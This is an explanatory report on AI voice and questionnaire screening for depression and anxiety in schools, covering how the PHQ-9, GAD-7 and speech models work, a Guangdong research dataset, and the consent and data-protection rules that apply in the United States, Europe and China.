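# Consent, oversight and data protection in AI mental health screening of schoolchildren

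## How AI mental health screening in schools works

In school mental health screening, every pupil in a class, year group or school answers the same short set of questions, to identify those who may be anxious or depressed and should have a proper assessment. The questions usually come in a questionnaire. In a newer version, pupils also log in to a web application and answer a few questions aloud, and software estimates from the recordings which of them may be unwell. Consent and privacy are harder to handle in this screening than in a hearing test because the pupils are minors, most are legally required to be at school, and many have told nobody about the things the questions cover.

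Programmes differ in who runs them and what they record. In Cincinnati, ten public schools adopted an iPhone app that analyses pupils' conversations with the school psychologist for signs of suicide risk, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Cincinnati Schools Roll Out Tech to Identify Teens Likely to Attempt Suicide*. In Aurora, Colorado, a University of Denver team had pupils aged 11 to 17 speak for about 90 seconds to compare a company's voice tool with standard questionnaires. The US National Science Foundation gave a small business $256,000 for a web game that would screen children as young as four from their voices and faces. China has gone furthest towards everyday use. The company iFlytek's system for testing, screening and intervention is in more than 4,900 schools, according to China Policy's *MoE backs AI-powered 'psychological assistants'*, and in October 2025 the education ministry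 encouraged local authorities to try AI in this work.

Researchers in Guangdong province in southern China collected recordings from more than 10,000 pupils during a school assessment and trained a model on them. Their published procedure covers most of the steps a pupil went through.

### Screening and diagnosis

Screening sorts a large group quickly, with some mistakes accepted, while a diagnosis concerns one person and requires a clinician. In England's 2017 survey of children's mental health, researchers collected information from parents, teachers and young people aged 11 and over. A small team of doctors and psychologists then weighed all of it against international diagnostic criteria before naming a condition (International Journal of Population Data Science, 2026). A school screening typically collects information from the pupil alone, over a few minutes. A positive result means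 only that someone should talk to the child.

Mental health screening takes place in schools mostly because that is where the children are. Half of the Americans aged 12 to 17 who receive mental health services get at least some of that care in an educational setting, Laura Erickson-Schroth of the Jed Foundation, a suicide prevention charity, told Blad (2025), in *RFK Jr., McMahon Say School Mental Health Screenings Turn Students Into Patients*. Many schools already check eyesight and hearing, so they can add mental health screening to an existing routine. In a nationally representative survey of 1,019 US public school principals in October 2024, 30.5% said their school required mental health screening. Illinois will be the first to require it statewide, for grades 3 to 12, by the 2027-28 school year.

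Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the US health secretary, and Linda McMahon, the education secretary, argued in September 2025 that screening medicalises ordinary childhood behaviour and risks over-diagnosis. School psychologists replied that screening doesn't produce a diagnosis and that schools don't give out medication based on the results. The psychologists are right about the definition, but that doesn't fully answer the worry, because a child or parent who hears "possibly depressed" may still take it as a diagnosis. Some school leaders also object that they have too few counsellors to respond to what screening finds.

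### PHQ-9 and GAD-7

Two questionnaires come up again and again. The PHQ-9 (Patient Health Questionnaire) has nine items on depression: loss of interest, low mood, sleep, tiredness, appetite, feeling like a failure, concentration, moving or speaking unusually slowly or restlessly, and thoughts of death or self-harm. The GAD-7 (Generalised Anxiety Disorder scale) has seven items on anxiety, such as being unable to stop worrying or to relax. For every item the pupil reports how often it was a problem over the past two weeks:

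- not at all: 0 points
- several days: 1 point
- more than half the days: 2 points
- nearly every day: 3 points

The score is the sum of the item scores, so the PHQ-9 runs from 0 to 27 and the GAD-7 from 0 to 21. A pupil who scores at or above the cut-off, often 10 on both, counts as possibly depressed or anxious. By convention, "moderate" symptoms also begin at 10.

A cutoff score of 10 on the PHQ-9 is a blunt measure. A pupil who answers "several days" to all nine items scores 9 and is not flagged, but if she changes one answer to "more than half the days", she scores 10 and the programme alerts the school. A pupil who reports thoughts of self-harm nearly every day, and no other symptoms, scores only 3, so a careful programme checks the ninth item, on self-harm, separately, whatever the total. Because the questionnaire covers only the past two weeks, a bad fortnight before exams can produce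 the same score as a long illness.

### What the software does with a voice

The idea that depression can be heard in speech is older than the software. It appears in the eighth item of the PHQ-9 depression questionnaire, which covers speaking so slowly that other people could have noticed.

Models that screen recordings of teenagers talking usually process the sound and the words separately before combining them. Software typically cuts the sound into slices of a few hundredths of a second and measures how much energy each slice has at each frequency. These measurements can be used to work out the speed, pauses, loudness, and rise and fall of the voice. A speech recogniser transcribes the words, and a language model turns the transcript into a long list of numbers, so that sentences with similar meanings get similar numbers. A neural network then combines the sound and word data into a single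 score, often between 0 and 1, which developers treat as the probability that the pupil is at risk.

Developers train the network to do that last step instead of writing rules by hand. They take thousands of recordings for which they already have an answer and adjust the network, a little at a time, until its output comes close to those answers. Then they test it on recordings they did not use for training. In Guangdong the answers came from the questionnaire and were roughly 1 for a pupil at or above the cut-off and 0 for a pupil below it. A network trained on these answers learns to predict whether a pupil would reach the questionnaire's cut-off, and its training includes no diagnoses.

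Michael Aratow, co-founder of Ellipsis Health, the company whose tool the Aurora team tested, says that some people under-report their symptoms on a form and others over-report them, but that a speaker can't fake both the words and the sound. This is one of the main selling points, but a study that judges the tool by its agreement with the PHQ-9 and GAD-7 can't show whether it is true. Suppose a boy hides his low mood on the form and the model rates him as at risk. The comparison counts this as the model's mistake, even though the form was wrong. Only a clinician's assessment could distinguish this case from a false alarm.

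It is also unclear how much the sound of a pupil's voice contributes. John Pestian, who built the Cincinnati app, told IEEE Spectrum that words accounted for most of the variation, and that he was "still scratching my head" over the acoustic markers. In a study of 60 adolescents, his program had detected that suicidal teenagers talked more about themselves and more in the past tense, paused for longer and spoke at a higher pitch. The sample was small, and suicide risk isn't the same as a questionnaire score. Still, if the result comes mostly from the words, it depends heavily on what the application asks and what a pupil is willing to say to a computer at school. The recording will then tend to contain accounts of family quarrels and the names of classmates as well as the pupil's tone of voice.

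### The chain, step by step

No two programmes are identical, and some skip a step or merge two. The usual order is this.

1. An education authority orders the screening, or a school approves it. In China the order comes from the top. The Ministry of Education, 教育部 (2021), told county education offices to assess pupils in upper primary, junior secondary and senior secondary school once a year. The national plan that followed, 教育部's *全面加强和改进新时代学生心理健康工作专项行动计划（2023—2025年）* (2023), made this at least once a school year and added vocational schools. Then in October 2025 the ministry set a limit from the other side: as a rule, no pupil should sit more than one assessment in a school year, as the Guiyang evening paper 贵阳晚报 reported in *教育部发布10条措施* (2025).

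2. The school tells the guardians, meaning the parents or other adults with legal responsibility for the child. With opt-in consent, no screening happens unless the guardian says yes. With opt-out consent, it goes ahead unless the guardian says no. Illinois lets its schools choose, Blad reports. The Chinese ministry's 2021 notice obliges teachers to talk closely with parents once a pupil shows abnormal signs, but it contains no step for asking them before the test. (Other Chinese laws bear on that.)

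3. The pupil logs in, with a teacher in the room or alone at home. In Aurora each participant had a web link and a personal access code. A code like that keeps the name off the recording, but whoever has the list of codes can put the name back, so the data is pseudonymised and not anonymised.

4. The pupil speaks and fills in the questionnaire. Some programmes have only one of the two.

5. The application uploads the recording and the answers to a server. The server may belong to the education authority, a university or a company. If it belongs to a company, this is the moment when a child's voice leaves the school system.

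6. Software works out a score. For the questionnaire that is addition, which any parent could check with a pencil. For the recording it is the network's figure, which a parent can't check at all.

7. Software raises a flag, the notice that a pupil's total has reached the cut-off or that the model has classed the pupil as at risk. Somebody chose where to put that line. A lower one catches more pupils in trouble, and more who are fine.

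8. The operator reports the flag to the school. Who opens the report varies: an office, a counsellor, a class teacher. In the American practice that Kelly Vaillancourt Strobach of the National Association of School Psychologists describes, the school passes a serious concern on to parents when other evidence, such as poor attendance, backs it up.

9. Somebody at the school follows up. This may be a conversation, a few sessions on handling conflict, or a referral to a clinic. A counsellor at a Shanghai secondary school told the news site 澎湃新闻, in *在学校被心理咨询老师评估为疑似抑郁状态后,学生如何才能返校读书?*, that she steps in when a pupil seems at risk, issues a consent form and advises the parents to go to a hospital, but that schools have no common procedure and she and her colleagues pass handbooks around among themselves.

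10. The authority, the school or the operator stores the result. The 2023 plan has schools keep a mental health file on each pupil and calls for safeguards against leaks.

The later steps are working under strain in Tianhe, a district of Guangdong's capital Guangzhou. The standing committee of the district's people's congress (天河区人大常委会) inspected how the district was applying the city's regulation on pupils' mental health and published the results in *关于检查天河区实施《广州市中小学生心理健康促进条例》情况的报告*. The inspectors found that all schools ran tests and checks at the start of both the spring and autumn terms, which might conflict with the ministry's new limit if the same pupils take a full test each time. All 119 schools had a full-time psychology teacher, and schools informed guardians when they found marked abnormality. Under a June 2025 agreement with a children's hospital, the district had referred eight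 pupils for treatment. That is very few for 119 schools, but the figure covers only this route and only some months of one year, so it is not a reliable measure of need.

The inspectors were more worried that a pupil's record wasn't transferred from primary to junior secondary school or on to senior secondary, so each new school started from nothing and lost time for early help. The district government (天河区政府) replied in *关于《关于检查天河区实施<广州市中小学生心理健康促进条例>情况的报告》审议意见研究处理情况的报告* that from spring 2026 all its schools would use one city platform for tests and crisis alerts, with a named person following each pupil on the alert list. This should help new counsellors, but it also means that a score from age eleven can still be on file when a pupil is fifteen. Some people evidently still thought the response to emergencies was too slow. In January 2026 a political adviser in Guangzhou was asking for a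 rapid response system linking police, health and education departments, as Zheng (2026) reported in *Ease teens' mental stress, city urged*.

### The Guangdong collection

The Guangdong recordings come from this system of yearly testing. In *Mental-Perceiver*, Qin, Liu and colleagues (2024) report that they collected them during a mandated annual assessment, for which they cite the same Guangzhou regulation, and with the approval of schools and education bureaus. Six of the seven authors list a company, Guangdong Shuye Intelligent Technology, as an affiliation. The dataset is called MMPsy, and the finished paper (Qin, Liu and colleagues, 2025) appeared in the proceedings of the AAAI conference on artificial intelligence.

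A pupil answered ten questions aloud in a custom web application and filled in one questionnaire, the GAD-7 in an anxiety interview or the PHQ-9 in a depression interview. The cut-off was 10 on both scales. The procedure included control questions, which are commonly used to catch people who click through without reading.

The operators reported pupils who scored over the cut-off to school offices. The questionnaire alone triggered these reports, so any Guangdong pupil who saw a counsellor as a result did so because of the sum of seven or nine item scores. The AI model played no part in the reports, because the researchers trained it on the data from the assessment, to predict questionnaire results from recordings and transcripts. The pupils' spoken answers were used for research. If a school later used such a model to flag pupils from their speech, that would be a new use that was not part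 of this project.

Much of what the pupils recorded never reached the model, because Qin and colleagues dropped more than half of the interviews.

| | Anxiety interviews | Depression interviews |
|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire | GAD-7 | PHQ-9 |
| Raw interviews | 17,247 | 11,306 |
| Interviews kept | 7,736 | 4,247 |
| Share kept | 45% | 38% |

Filtering on this scale is normal for recordings made in schools, where rooms are noisy and pupils get bored, but it could bias the result. If pupils in distress are more likely to mumble, stay silent or rush through the form, filtering removes them more often than other pupils. The model is then trained on a group that is somewhat healthier, or at least more talkative, than the pupils it would screen in use. Test results from the remaining interviews would also be a weaker guide to how the model performs across a whole school than they appear.

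The paper's summary of participants also appears to swap the gender counts for the anxiety and depression sets. The numbers of boys and girls add up to 4,266 for the anxiety set and 7,758 for the depression set, but each total is close to the size of the other set. This looks like a minor typing error, but anyone who wants to know whether the model works equally well for girls and boys should check the figures before using them.

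Qin and colleagues write that the participants consented, with guidance from teachers or social workers. They mention neither guardians nor an ethics board, but conference papers are short, and a school may well have sent guardians a letter that the researchers saw no reason to describe.

Qin and colleagues also call the pupils volunteers, which is odd because they describe the assessment as mandated. Both could be true if the yearly questionnaire was compulsory and the spoken part optional, or if pupils could refuse the research use of their recordings but still had to sit the test. They don't specify which parts were voluntary, and a thirteen-year-old at a school computer, with a teacher explaining what to do next, might not have known either.

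## Guardian consent and school approval in law

The Guangdong researchers had approval from schools and education bureaus, and they report that the pupils consented. Whether that is enough depends on where the school is. Schools everywhere can admit researchers and give them time with pupils. A school cannot simply sign in a parent's place in any of the legal systems described here, though an American rule on children's websites comes close to allowing it. Most disputes are about when the law requires a parent's signature and what a school may conclude from a parent's silence.

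### Required and optional surveys in the United States

The main American law is the Protection of Pupil Rights Amendment (PPRA), which Congress passed in 1978 and has rewritten since. It applies to schools and education agencies that receive money from the federal Department of Education, including nearly every public school. It covers eight sensitive topics, including the "mental or psychological problems" of a pupil or the pupil's family. EducationCounsel (2026), an education policy consultancy, lists the others as political beliefs, sex behaviour, illegal or self-incriminating conduct, criticism of close relatives, confidential relationships such as those with doctors, religion, and income.

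Lawyers have long distinguished between required and optional surveys on these topics. If a school requires the pupil to take part, a parent must first agree in writing. If taking part is optional, the school must tell parents beforehand, let them inspect the questions, and leave the child out if they ask. Lawyers have also typically applied the PPRA's consent rule only to activities that the department funds. For years the department's own model notice to parents took the same approach, with written consent for required surveys that the department funded and an opt-out for any other survey on the protected topics.

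Many districts use an opt-out process. In Seattle, parents who want to inspect a screening tool called Check Yourself, or keep their child out of it, contact a specialist at the school, and Seattle Public Schools' *Protection of Pupil Rights Amendment* page links to information in six languages. New York City's school system tells parents in its *Annual PPRA Notification (School Year 2025-26)* that they may inspect any survey on the protected topics before a school uses it. The U.S. Department of Education also enforces the opt-out. In *US Department of Education Finds Burlington Public Schools Violated Federal Parental Rights*, it faulted a district for ignoring parents who had asked to keep their children out of a survey on sex, drugs and gender identity.

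The PHQ-9 plainly falls under the PPRA's mental health topic. A voice tool meant to detect depression probably does too, even if it only asks a pupil to describe her weekend, because the statute covers any "survey, analysis, or evaluation" that reveals psychological problems.

### The federal letters of 2026

The Bruman Group's *The Federal Update* (2026) explains that the department must remind states and districts of these duties every year. The reminder of 26 August 2026, signed by Frank Miller, director of the department's Student Privacy Policy Office, went much further than usual.

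Miller wrote that the office will treat any survey on a protected topic as required if school staff give it to pupils, even when the school calls it optional. K-12 Dive reports that an opt-out would then no longer be enough and the school would need a parent's written consent. Miller named mental health screening tools, including those that ask about emotional wellbeing and social interactions. In his view, the rule also no longer depends on whether federal money pays for the particular survey. AESA, an association of education service agencies, called the move from opt-out to written consent a notable change.

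Miller reasons that a pupil may feel pressure to fill in a form from a teacher because she wants to please the teacher, because her friends are doing so, or because she fears what will happen if she refuses. In the passages that Deseret News (2026) quotes, he concludes that the school has in effect left the child to decide on her own. This description fits many classrooms and would also fit the Guangdong collection.

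It fits less well when the school has written to the parents and they could have refused, because the child is then not deciding alone. The letter's reading also leaves few surveys under the opt-out rule. Congress wrote that rule for optional surveys on the same eight topics, but if every survey given by school staff counts as required, hardly any optional ones are left except those run by outsiders. Judges tend to distrust a reading that leaves part of a statute with almost no effect. The department could answer that a school that wanted to avoid asking parents would call its survey optional, and that Congress can't have meant that label to settle the matter.

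In October the Justice and Education departments wrote to state attorneys general about districts' "patterns of noncompliance" with the PPRA and with FERPA, the federal law on education records. Modan (2026), in *Trump administration threatens federal funds over mental health screenings*, described the letter as a threat to funding. According to *New DOJ Opinion Signals Stepped-Up FERPA and PPRA Enforcement*, a post by AASA, the school superintendents' association, the Justice Department has also released a legal opinion on the two laws that covers consent for surveys and evaluations.

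### Illinois and its opt-out

Illinois has the most to lose from the new reading. The *Mental health screenings* section of the state's School Code requires districts to offer a screening at least once a year to pupils in grades 3 to 12, starting in the 2027-28 school year. The duty applies only in years when the state has obtained a tool that includes a self-report option and is free for districts. An adviser to the governor told CNN that the state was looking at self-guided questionnaires similar to the PHQ-9 and GAD-7. The state's model procedures for districts must include an opt-out.

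Illinois law requires districts to offer the screening, but families can decline it. The Illinois chapter of the American Academy of Pediatrics tells parents in *Universal Mental Health Screening in Illinois Public Schools* (2025) that taking part is voluntary and that they can opt out at any time. However, America First Legal, a conservative legal group, described the law as requiring every school to screen all pupils in those grades in *Request for Investigation Regarding Illinois Violation of the PPRA* (2025), a complaint it filed with Miller's office on behalf of Illinois parents.

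The Illinois State Board of Education's *Universal Mental Health Screening Non-Regulatory Guidance for School Districts* (August 2026) leaves the choice between opt-in and opt-out to districts. Its most useful point is that permission to take part in screening and permission to use the results are separate legal steps.

Suppose a ten-year-old's parents do nothing when the notice comes home, so she fills in the questionnaire under her district's opt-out. Her score passes the cut-off, and the school psychologist would like to send it to a clinic. The parents' silence covered the questionnaire and nothing more. Counselling, a referral or a disclosure each needs appropriate consent of its own. Where the state's mental health confidentiality law applies, consent to disclosure must be in writing and must state:

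- who will receive the information
- the purpose
- what kind of information it is
- the right to inspect and copy it
- any consequences of refusing
- the date on which the consent expires
- the right to withdraw it

Blanket consent is invalid. The board warns districts against relying on the general release forms they use for education records. It adds that pupils aged 12 and over have their own rights over this information.

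The board's sequence suits a paper questionnaire, where the school has a result before it decides whom to tell. With a voice application, the recording may reach a company's server before there is any result. A district that uses one should probably ask guardians about the recording and the company at the start, separately from whether the child may take part.

The board also gives districts criteria for choosing between opt-in and opt-out consent, and under these criteria the questionnaires the state is considering appear to be candidates for opt-in. Features that may call for opt-in, the more protective model, include questions on depression, trauma or suicidality; administration or interpretation by licensed clinical staff; and results that count as mental health records. Questionnaires like the PHQ-9 are designed to ask about depression. In practice, a cautious district may therefore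 find opt-out harder to adopt than the political argument suggests.

On 30 October the federal department gave the board until 13 November to revise its guidance or face enforcement, which could include the loss of federal funds. The department objected that an opt-out is "insufficient for required evaluations", according to WTTW News' *Trump Administration Demands Changes to Illinois Policies on School Mental Health Screenings* (2026). The department also objected that schools may keep results out of a pupil's official record. By 5 November the board had confirmed receiving the correspondence and declined to say more, according to Barker (2026), in *Trump administration demands Illinois change school mental health screening policies*.

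### What each side argues

The practical argument for opt-in consent is that opt-out letters can get lost. Marsha McClary, who chairs a county chapter of the parents' group Moms for Liberty, told Barker that parents may not see that they can opt out, or may not make their refusal clear. America First Legal argues that a mental health questionnaire differs from an eye test because a child's answers could lead to a visit from the child protection agency. Illinois school staff must report suspected child abuse, which the state defines to include harm to emotional health. Parents therefore have more at stake than in an eye test, but the group overstates the duty to report when it suggests that schools must pass on the screening results themselves. Staff must report when they have reasonable cause to suspect abuse, and a high score on its own is weak evidence of that.

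Supporters of an opt-out argue that an opt-in would miss some children. The Illinois board cites evidence that participation is considerably higher when schools take silence as agreement, and it warns districts that choose opt-in to check that no group drops out. Miller (2026), in *Republicans’ War on Mental Health Support for Youth*, written for the National Youth Rights Association, argues that parental consent requirements endanger children in abusive homes. This is a serious objection to any parental veto, but it gives little support to the opt-out in particular, because an abusive parent who reads the letter can refuse under either system. The opt-out helps only the child whose parent doesn't read the letter or doesn't reply.

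Supporters of opt-in consent worry partly about parents who would have refused but never saw the letter, while supporters of opt-out consent worry partly about parents who would have agreed but never returned the form. A school that phones the families who haven't answered would reach some of each.

### Whether the letter binds schools

Department guidance doesn't bind schools in the way a statute does. The U.S. Department of Education's *SPPO Guidance List* (2025) describes guidance documents as statements of policy or interpretations of a statute or regulation. A school's duty comes from the Protection of Pupil Rights Amendment (PPRA), and since the Supreme Court's 2024 *Loper Bright* decision, federal judges must interpret unclear statutes themselves, without deferring to the agency that enforces them. The department also can't cut off a school's funding on the basis of a letter alone.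 It must first find that the school has broken the law and then fail to secure voluntary compliance.

Districts may well give way long before that point. The school district of Topeka, Kansas, signed an agreement with the department in August 2026 over its gender identity policies. The Bruman Group reports that the district disagreed with the finding and maintained that it had always complied, but wanted to keep its federal funding and avoid the cost of a lawsuit. If many districts obey a letter for such reasons, it can change practice across the country even if no court has agreed with it.

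The first ruling on the letter's interpretation may come from Kansas. On 1 September the Justice Department (2026) sued Kansas City, Kansas Public Schools over what it calls secret gender transitions. The complaint includes a PPRA claim that the district denied parents the right to consent to assessments of their child's gender identity, and EducationCounsel expects the case to test some of the letter's interpretations. But a gender plan is very different from a depression questionnaire, so a judge could decide the case without settling what "required" means for screening.

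Other recent cases help less than their prominence suggests:

- In *Mirabelli v. Bonta*, in March 2026, the Supreme Court sided with parents against California policies that kept pupils' gender identity from them. The justices found that the parents were likely to win on their constitutional claims, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Parental Rights and Student Gender Transitions at School*. Those policies kept parents in the dark, whereas an opt-out starts with a notice to them.
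- In *Stovall v. Jefferson County Board of Education*, a Kentucky mother wanted copies of a school's mental health survey. The courts ruled against her, and in June 2026 the Supreme Court declined to hear the case. The dispute was over copying the survey, and the school had let her look at it.
- In *C.N. v. Ridgewood*, in 2005, a federal appeals court considered a New Jersey survey of pupils on drugs, sex and suicide. The judges thought a jury could find that the school had in fact made pupils take it, but they rejected the families' constitutional claims, largely because the survey was anonymous and the district used only combined results.

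The Ridgewood case is the most instructive of these. The judges looked at what had happened in those classrooms, while Miller's letter presumes pressure whenever a member of staff hands out the form. The district won because of anonymity, which a screening programme can't offer because its purpose is to find out which pupils need help.

Some lawmakers have proposed requiring opt-in consent by law. The Illinois General Assembly's *HB4115* (2025) would replace the opt-out in the state's model procedures with an opt-in and require schools to send at least three written notices a year, one of them by first-class post. After the state law passed, the Illinois congresswoman Mary Miller reintroduced a bill that, according to Axios' *Illinois becomes first state requiring universal student mental‑health screenings* (2025), would require written parental consent for the screenings. Keane's *IL Congresswoman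 aims to flip student screening law* (2026) reports that she was still pressing the case before a House committee in July 2026. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Parents Opt-in Protection Act* (2025) would amend the same PPRA subsection that the department relies on. Lawyers defending Illinois would surely ask why Congress needs to change the PPRA if it already forbids the opt-out. Legislators often propose bills to remove doubt, so this isn't conclusive, but it does suggest that supporters of opt-in thought the current law was not entirely clear.

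America First Legal also anticipated a defence based on the PPRA's exception for state law, which the group reads as protecting only states that require schools to notify parents. Illinois might try to use another part of the exception, which covers any "physical examination or screening" that state law permits or requires, though a questionnaire about mood isn't obviously physical. In any case, the exception lifts only the notice and opt-out duties, so it wouldn't defeat a demand for written consent.

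### When a company collects the answers

The PPRA applies to schools. If children under 13 log in to a company's web application, the company has its own duties under the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act of 1998 (COPPA), which the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces through a rule. Before collecting these children's personal information, a commercial operator must notify a parent and obtain consent by a method that gives reasonable assurance that the parent is the one agreeing, such as a signed form. A recording of the child's voice has counted as personal information since 2013.

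The FTC's children's privacy rule comes closest in American law to letting a school consent for a parent. Since first issuing the rule, the FTC has accepted that a school may consent on parents' behalf when a company collects pupils' data for the school's use and benefit and for no other commercial purpose. FTC staff advise that the school or district, not an individual teacher, should make that decision. A reading app fits these terms easily, but a depression screening is a harder case because it isn't obvious that a pupil's mental health is the kind of educational matter the FTC had in mind. A company that kept recordings from the screening to improve a product it sells elsewhere would have an even weaker case for relying on the school's consent.

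In 2023 the FTC brought a case against Edmodo, an online classroom platform that had collected data from children under 13 and used it to sell advertising. Edmodo left schools and teachers to obtain parents' consent, and its terms of service stated that they were solely responsible for complying with the law. The FTC argued that Edmodo could not rely on schools' authorisation once it used the data for advertising, and that it had not given teachers the information they needed to obtain parents' consent properly. The settlement included a $6 million penalty, which the government suspended because the company could not pay, and a ban on requiring pupils to hand over more data than an activity needs. The lesson for companies that sell screening tools is that a clause in a contract with a school does not transfer their legal duty to the school.

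In 2023 the FTC also proposed to write school consent into the rule, under a written agreement between the company and the school. It left that part out when it finished amending the rule in January 2025, because the Department of Education was planning changes to the regulations on education records and the two might have clashed. The Bruman Group reported in August 2026 that the department still intended to issue those regulations. School consent therefore still rests on the FTC's guidance.

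Other amendments also affect voice screening, and companies had until April 2026 to comply with most of them. An operator now needs separate parental consent before it discloses a child's data to third parties, unless the disclosure is integral to the service. Voiceprints that can identify a person count as personal information. An exception covers companies that collect a child's voice only to respond to the child's own request, such as a spoken search, and then delete the recording at once. It wouldn't cover a screening, because the child hasn't requested anything.

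COPPA doesn't protect pupils aged 13 and over, who make up most of a secondary school, and it generally doesn't apply to universities or non-profit researchers. When a principal accepts a company's terms on behalf of a class of eleven-year-olds, this deals with the company's duty to parents under COPPA, but the school must still meet its own duty under the PPRA.

### Consent in the European Union and the United Kingdom

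Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), and the version of it that the United Kingdom kept after leaving the EU, an organisation needs a legal ground before it handles anyone's personal data, and consent is only one of six. Health data needs a further justification from a separate list. A PHQ-9 score is health data, and a recording that software analyses for signs of depression almost certainly becomes health data too. Neither list includes a head teacher's approval. The school is usually the controller, the body that decides why and how to use the data, so its approval is its own decision to go ahead, and it still needs a legal ground.

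If the school chooses consent as its legal basis, that consent must be free, specific, informed and unambiguous, and for health data it must also be explicit. The hard part is ensuring that it is free. The GDPR's introductory text warns against relying on consent where there is a clear imbalance between the two sides, particularly when one of them is a public authority. Parents deciding whether to sign know that the school marks their child's work, writes her references and can make her years there easier or harder.

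The Swedish data protection authority applied this reasoning in 2019. A secondary school in the municipality of Skellefteå had used facial recognition for three weeks to register the attendance of 22 pupils, with their guardians' consent. The authority held that the consent was invalid, because pupils depend on the school, and that taking attendance didn't justify such intrusive technology. It fined the municipality 200,000 kronor. The school had obtained the opt-in consent that American campaigners ask for, but in Europe such consent can be invalid because of who requests it.

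Pupils' consent to a public school's use of their data can be valid. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national data protection authorities, gives the example of a school asking to print pupils' photographs in its magazine. Their consent is valid as long as they can refuse without being denied education or services. Consent to a voluntary voice recording might be valid for the same reason if pupils could take an ordinary lesson instead and someone other than the class teacher collected the forms. However, the content of a recording is far more sensitive than a photograph, and the school would have to prove that refusing did not disadvantage the pupil.

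Silence can't count as consent. Chelmer Valley High School in Chelmsford, England, introduced facial recognition for canteen payments in March 2023. It sent parents a letter with a slip to return if they did not want their child to take part, and did not ask for active agreement until that November. In July 2024 the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, reprimanded the school, which had not carried out an impact assessment beforehand. The regulator also pointed out that most of the pupils were old enough to consent for themselves, so the letter to parents had deprived them of the choice.

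Both cases concerned facial recognition, and a mental health screening doesn't identify anyone by their features. The GDPR's consent rules are the same for both uses, because biometric data used for identification and health data are both on its list of specially protected data. But the difference matters in England and Wales. Since September 2013, schools there have needed written consent from at least one parent before they use a child's biometric data for automated recognition, and the child's objection overrides the parent's consent. This law covers using a pupil's voice to identify her, but not using it to guess whether she is depressed.

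So a European school that wants to screen everyone would do better to look for a ground other than consent:

- *Public task.* A public school may handle data when this is necessary for a task that the law gives it. Pupils and guardians then have a right to object, and the school must stop unless it can show compelling reasons to continue.
- *Legal obligation.* This works only where a law actually obliges the school to screen.
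- *Health care.* Among the extra justifications for health data is preventive care by a professional bound by secrecy. It suits a school nurse or psychologist better than a class teacher or a software company.
- *Substantial public interest.* This needs a basis in national law. The UK has one for safeguarding children, which allows an organisation to act without consent where, for instance, asking for it would undermine the protection.

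Each of these depends on necessity, and a whole-school screening is hard to call necessary if a counsellor could find most of the same pupils by less intrusive means. The safeguarding condition fits a teacher's worry about one boy much better than it fits recording all nine hundred pupils. A European school can still inform families and remove any child whose parent objects, an arrangement that looks like the Illinois opt-out. Legally, though, the school is relying on its public task and respecting a right to object, so calling this "consent" in the letter would repeat Chelmer Valley's mistake.

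The GDPR also requires a guardian to give or authorise consent to online services offered directly to a child under 16. Countries may lower this age to as little as 13, as the UK has done. According to the regulation's introductory text, a guardian's consent should not be necessary for preventive or counselling services offered directly to a child. The drafters evidently had in mind children who can't safely ask at home, who also concern youth rights campaigners in the United States. A helpline website could rely on this, but a screening that a school arranges for everybody is less clearly a service that the child has chosen.

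### Consent in Chinese law

China's Personal Information Protection Law, in force since November 2021, classes all personal information of children under 14 as sensitive, along with everyone's health data and biometric identifiers. Article 31 requires anyone who handles the data of a child under 14 to obtain consent from a parent or other guardian and to adopt special rules for handling it. Consent to the use of sensitive data must be separate from any general agreement. The Law on the Protection of Minors also requires guardian consent for handling these children's data online, unless national laws or central government regulations provide otherwise.

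Neither the school nor the education bureau can therefore consent on behalf of a child under 14. A school that wanted to proceed without asking guardians would have to argue that it needs no consent. It could base this argument on Article 13, under which organisations need no consent for what is necessary to perform their statutory duties. This exemption also overrides consent requirements elsewhere in the law, apparently including Article 31. The school could argue that it is performing such a duty because the authorities order it to assess pupils every year.

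How far this goes depends on what counts as a statutory duty. The yearly assessment rests on a notice and a plan from the education ministry and, in Guangzhou, on the city's regulation on pupils' mental health. A ministry notice isn't a statute. A city regulation is binding local legislation, but under the Law on the Protection of Minors only national laws and central government regulations can create an exception. A school could argue that Article 13 is itself national law and provides the exception. The wording supports either view, so asking the guardians would be the cautious course, and an inexpensive one.

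In practice, schools seem to involve guardians more after the test than before it. Schools in Tianhe, which work under the Guangzhou regulation, told guardians about marked abnormality, but guardians who first hear of the test then have had no chance to refuse it. The national Mental Health Law likewise has schools and teachers discuss a pupil's mental health with the parents. It also forbids anyone to examine a person medically for a mental disorder against their will unless a law provides otherwise. A pupil therefore can't be forced to go to a hospital for scoring 12 on a questionnaire, although the ban doesn't obviously cover the questionnaire itself. The safeguards against leaks in the ministry's 2023 plan protect data that a school already holds and don't determine whether the school may collect the data.

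Qin and colleagues report that schools, education bureaus and the pupils themselves agreed to the collection. That may be enough for pupils aged 14 and over, because Article 31 doesn't apply to them. But junior secondary pupils in China are usually between 12 and 15, so if the collection included the lower years, some of the voice recordings probably came from children whose guardians had to agree.

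If nobody asked the guardians, the statutory-duty argument covers only part of the project. It might justify the yearly questionnaire, which the authorities ordered. It is much harder to apply to the voice recordings, which a team with company ties made for a research dataset and which no regulation obliges a school to supply. The researchers could have settled the matter by stating whether anyone asked the guardians, and a school that wants to repeat their procedure should make sure it can state that someone did.

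### Who must agree, and what a refusal does

| Situation | Who must agree | In what form | If the answer is no |
|---|---|---|---|
| US, PPRA: required survey on mental health | Parent | In writing, beforehand | The school may not require the pupil to take part |
| US, PPRA: optional survey on mental health | Nobody, but the parent can object | Notice, a chance to inspect, opt-out | The school leaves the pupil out |
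| US, the same survey as the August 2026 letter reads the law | Parent, whenever school staff give the survey | In writing, beforehand | The school leaves the pupil out, and risks federal funds if it goes ahead |
| Illinois: taking part | Parent | Opt-in or opt-out, as the district decides | The school doesn't screen the pupil |
| Illinois: disclosing results under the confidentiality law | Parent for under-12s; older pupils have rights of their own | In writing, with recipient, purpose and expiry date | The school may not disclose, apart from legal exceptions |
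| US, COPPA: a company collects data from under-13s | Parent, or the school for school purposes only | Verifiable consent, or the school's authorisation | The company may not collect the data |
| EU and UK: school relies on consent | Pupil or guardian, depending on age and maturity | Explicit, free and active; silence doesn't count | No disadvantage to the pupil, who can also withdraw later |
| EU and UK: school relies on its public task | Nobody, but the law must give the school the task | Information to families | The school stops, unless it has compelling reasons |
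| China: pupil under 14 | Parent or other guardian | Separate consent | No collection, unless a statutory duty applies |
| China: pupil of 14 or over | The pupil | Separate consent for health data | No collection, unless a statutory duty applies |
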